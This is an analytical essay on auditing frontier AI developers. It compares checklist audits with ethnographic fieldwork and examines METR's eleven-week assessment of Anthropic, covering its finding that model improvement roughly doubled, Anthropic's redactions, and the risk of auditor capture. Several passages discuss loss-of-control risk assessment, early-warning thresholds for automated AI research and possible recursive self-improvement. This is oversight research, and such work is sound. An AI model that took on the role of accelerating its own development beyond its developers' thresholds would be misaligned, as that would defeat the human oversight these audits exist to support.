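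An auditor who gets to know the staff may also come to trust them too readily, as the Glasgow physicists risked doing with Chekhov's team. That trust can still affect his judgment when he uses a checklist, because he has to decide whether each answer is good enough. But a colleague who has never met the staff can read the same answers and disagree.

Audits of documents can also find serious faults, as METR did in Anthropic's staff survey. Gomez and colleagues describe another case, in which METR recommended improvements to OpenAI's methods for testing one of its models after reviewing only documentation.

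The main weakness of a standard audit is that if the checklist leaves out an important practice, auditors will miss it at every developer, and their agreement will make the results look more reliable than they are. Developers will also learn what the auditors count, as Power found hospitals and universities did. A standard audit is still the right minimum for every developer, and its low cost leaves money for open-ended work where a safety decision depends heavily on staff judgement. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, which rested on one officer's judgement, would have been a good candidate for that work.

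## Observers inside AI developers: proposals and the first cases

Airlines and control centres put observers beside people at work because documents and interviews miss part of what those people do. Researchers have proposed similar fieldwork for AI developers since at least 2020. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. But METR saw mostly records and interviewed staff, so its assessment shows more about the value of access than about that of watching people work.

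### Fieldwork as part of an audit

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it, before release. One early step is an ethnographic field study, which they wanted because each team's decisions, such as the choice of a dataset, can be sensible on their own and still combine badly. The fieldwork they described was largely collecting documents and interviewing people close to the development, so it was much closer to elicitation than to Mackay's four months among controllers. But it comes before the testing, so something an engineer mentions in passing can still change what the auditors test.

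Wu went further in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) by proposing that a researcher stay in the laboratory while the work is going on. Most ethics audits start from a fixed list of principles and examine a model that already exists. An auditor at the drug company AstraZeneca, for example, turned the principle "fair" into two statements, one about using inclusive datasets and one about treating people equitably, and then looked for evidence to support them in interviews and company documents. Wu objects that such an audit misses which alternatives the developers considered and why they chose the one they did. Official documents tend to give a tidied account, and the interviews take place after the choice has been made.

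Wu tried the fieldwork between October and December 2023 at the Belgrade AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. The laboratory was building a system to transcribe and summarize recordings of international conferences, with a chatbot to answer questions about them. Wu visited twice, joined online meetings, looked at some of the code and interviewed people to check interpretations. Wu recorded what happened separately from reflections on what it meant, so that a reader can dispute an interpretation without doubting the facts.

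The chatbot shows what such notes could add. One model picks out the transcript passages that seem relevant to a user's question, and another writes an answer from them. Suppose the developers used only a few passages per answer to keep the chatbot fast, and as a result delegates who spoke briefly rarely appeared in its answers. An auditor who tested the finished chatbot might notice the missing delegates, but he would be less likely to learn that somebody had suggested using more passages and that the group had decided against it in a two-minute exchange, which a researcher in the meeting would have heard.

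Wu calls the record an ethnographic audit trail. The case for it rests on one project, and Wu leaves substantiating the method to later research. It would also be harder to use at a frontier AI developer, where many teams work in parallel and one researcher could attend only a small fraction of the meetings. Recording half-formed remarks by identifiable people might make them more guarded, which is why the cockpit and control room surveys leave out names. Still, the trail is one of the few proposals that would record options at the time people reject them.

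### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself.

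The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and on the computing power used for training, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week per person, the team had roughly 1,100 working hours. Even at two hours each, the interviews themselves would have filled only about 30 hours of the schedule.

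In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". That phrase overstates the access METR had for the assessment it published in November. An employee can overhear a complaint or come across a document that nobody thought to mention. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica notes, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models. The access still exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa, and included time with researchers who could explain what the internal numbers meant.

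Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway by dropping a check that METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. It disclosed the change, so readers know that the question went unanswered, but they can't tell whether the answer would have been embarrassing.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

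METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the results as multiples of the earlier rate.

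| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

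The second row understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. A different assumption about the distribution of task difficulty can change the estimate substantially, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and an unusually slow period before late 2025 would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

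Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Including the recent unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider could not have made this correction by reading the public documents more carefully.

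METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. This estimate was much weaker than the finding about computing power, since Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### What the August risk report left unclear

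METR's headline figure compares two periods. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report used a slightly different measure and put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI.

A rough calculation connects the two. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is three times as fast as before, the multiple is about 2.1, and if it is 1.3 times as fast, about 1.2. The true multiples would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's "less than two", but also with a figure above two.

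That makes it more important that the public version left out the company's caveat that the speed-up might exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration, so without the caveat, readers of the public version had less reason to suspect that the company might be at its own threshold.

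Comparing the two versions doesn't show who proposed the shorter wording, whether anyone objected, or what reason they gave. An audit trail like Wu's might have recorded that discussion if the researcher had been in the room. That record would have helped readers judge whether the change was careless or a deliberate choice to sound more certain.

### What kind of knowledge METR gained

More data does not necessarily give auditors more access to tacit knowledge. The table classifies some of what METR learned, based on Bot Mutiny's summary of the evidence METR listed as withheld and on the staff remarks that Brinsa reports. The classifications are judgement calls.

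| What METR learned | Kind of knowledge | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| How unreleased models scored, and when most employees could use them | Withheld: Anthropic had records | The trend with the internal models included |
| Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | Withheld | A description of what was missing |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Withheld, perhaps partly unrecorded before METR asked | METR's conclusion without the details |
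| Researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas | Probably unrecorded | The remark itself |
| Hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, in one researcher's view | Unrecorded opinion | The remark itself |
| Models show "signs of life" in more autonomous research | Unrecorded as a statement, possibly tacit in its basis | The phrase and METR's summary |

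Most of what METR gained was withheld knowledge. An auditor with a right to see Anthropic's records would have learned much of it without spending weeks with the company, if they had known which records to request.

The interviews added unrecorded knowledge that the numbers could not supply. A chart might show that researchers are running far more experiments, but not that they used to abandon ideas because writing the code took too long. Without that explanation, an auditor might credit a larger staff or more computing power. The researcher who credited hiring gave METR a competing explanation to consider. Both remarks are easy to understand once stated, and an auditor could look for evidence of either in the company's records.

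The phrase "signs of life" is the most likely to reflect tacit knowledge. Researchers who use a model every day may recognise an unusually good suggestion before they can say what made it good. But they could also use the phrase out of enthusiasm. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible because people can work much faster on their own tasks while the whole company waits for a training run.

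An observer could have tried to find out what the phrase rested on by sitting with researchers as they decided which of a model's proposals to pursue, noting their choices and checking later whether those proposals worked. METR did not design its assessment to do this. If researchers at Anthropic have a reliable feel for which ideas a model should pursue, the assessment gives the public little information about that skill.

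METR reports that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Part of this is ordinary scientific uncertainty, which no amount of time with staff would remove. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but even then they would share every gap in the company's own understanding.

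### The evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Even without the redacted material, the benchmark trend is reasonable evidence of acceleration, with a main estimate of 1.9 and a range that goes down to 1.1. METR's estimate of AI's share is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see some of what METR used to weigh the competing explanations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter most to a government deciding how urgently to act, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

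Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster AI development is itself a danger, publishing those details would be irresponsible. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't tell from the stated reasons whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular redaction.

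METR's terms limited the damage. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes how it works with companies on projects the public might rely on. Under its October 2026 approach to transparency, METR disclosed where the redactions mattered, and readers can at least learn from its table what kinds of evidence to ask for.

A disclosure like this can still miss the details that convey situated practice. In its earlier pilot with four companies, METR judged subjectively which redactions were relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed some "interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims, and METR did not note those removals in the text. An anecdote about how engineers handle a warning could be the most useful sentence in the report for a reader who wants to know how people work, even though it may look dispensable when the conclusion stands without it.

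Deeper access also gives a company more to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October review, and Anthropic redacted nothing, although it had the right to veto publication. In November METR had stronger terms and far more evidence, but redactions kept most of the best evidence from the public. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare companies' openness, since a company can keep the number low by showing the auditor very little.

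Cotra (2026) had set a more demanding standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If outside scientists could see the evidence, they could form their own view and recognise an evaluator who was too friendly to the company. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although METR withheld its prompts and code. An incident may be easier to describe openly than the methods a company uses to speed up its research.

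Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then question the evidence without publishing it, though they would need expert help to interpret it. A second group of evaluators could independently examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms. If their estimate differed, the public would learn how much the estimate depends on who makes it. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed period, once it had lost most of its value to competitors. That period might be fairly short because the field moves fast, but the public would still receive any warning late.

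### When a guest adopts the host's assumptions

An auditor is captured when they start to protect the organisation they audit or to see its risks as its staff do. Money is the most familiar cause of capture. METR is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses many free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. Anthropic also supplied tokens for this assessment, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

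METR could find another donor, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal training data. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had also admitted that the need for good relationships influenced the design of its earlier pilot, where it offered companies a "silent exit". These admissions help readers allow for the pressure, but a law that guaranteed access would do more to reduce it, because an auditor could then publish an unwelcome finding without risking future access.

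Job offers can also create conflicts of interest, because frontier developers want to hire people who can evaluate frontier models. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. This is a sensible precaution, but in such a small field the reviewer may later receive an offer too.

The hardest form of influence to detect involves no favours. An evaluator who learns from Anthropic's researchers how to read an ambiguous internal measure may also learn which explanations they consider silly. The nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, partly because of this kind of closeness. Eleven weeks is much shorter, but the Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russian team within days.

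There is some evidence against capture in this case. METR criticised the wording of Anthropic's public report and said the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. The team was not unanimous about the main estimate. METR also included models from other developers in one analysis, which reduced the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR offered the reading more flattering to Anthropic, that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, but also said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

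Yet METR's conclusion was close to what Anthropic's leaders already believed. McCandlish wrote that many of the findings matched his own views. Ryan Greenblatt, of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. An evaluator who moves towards the host's view may have seen good evidence or may have spent too long hearing one side. Normally an outsider could read the evidence and judge which, but here most of the best evidence is redacted.

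Evaluators can make this easier to judge by publishing what they expect to find, and what would change their minds, before they enter the company. Afterwards they could say which evidence changed each estimate and by how much, even if they had to describe that evidence vaguely. A colleague who had stayed outside could then read the same records without the staff's explanations and make a separate estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, the explanations would have had a large influence on the result, and the evaluators would need to work out whether the staff had taught them something or only persuaded them.
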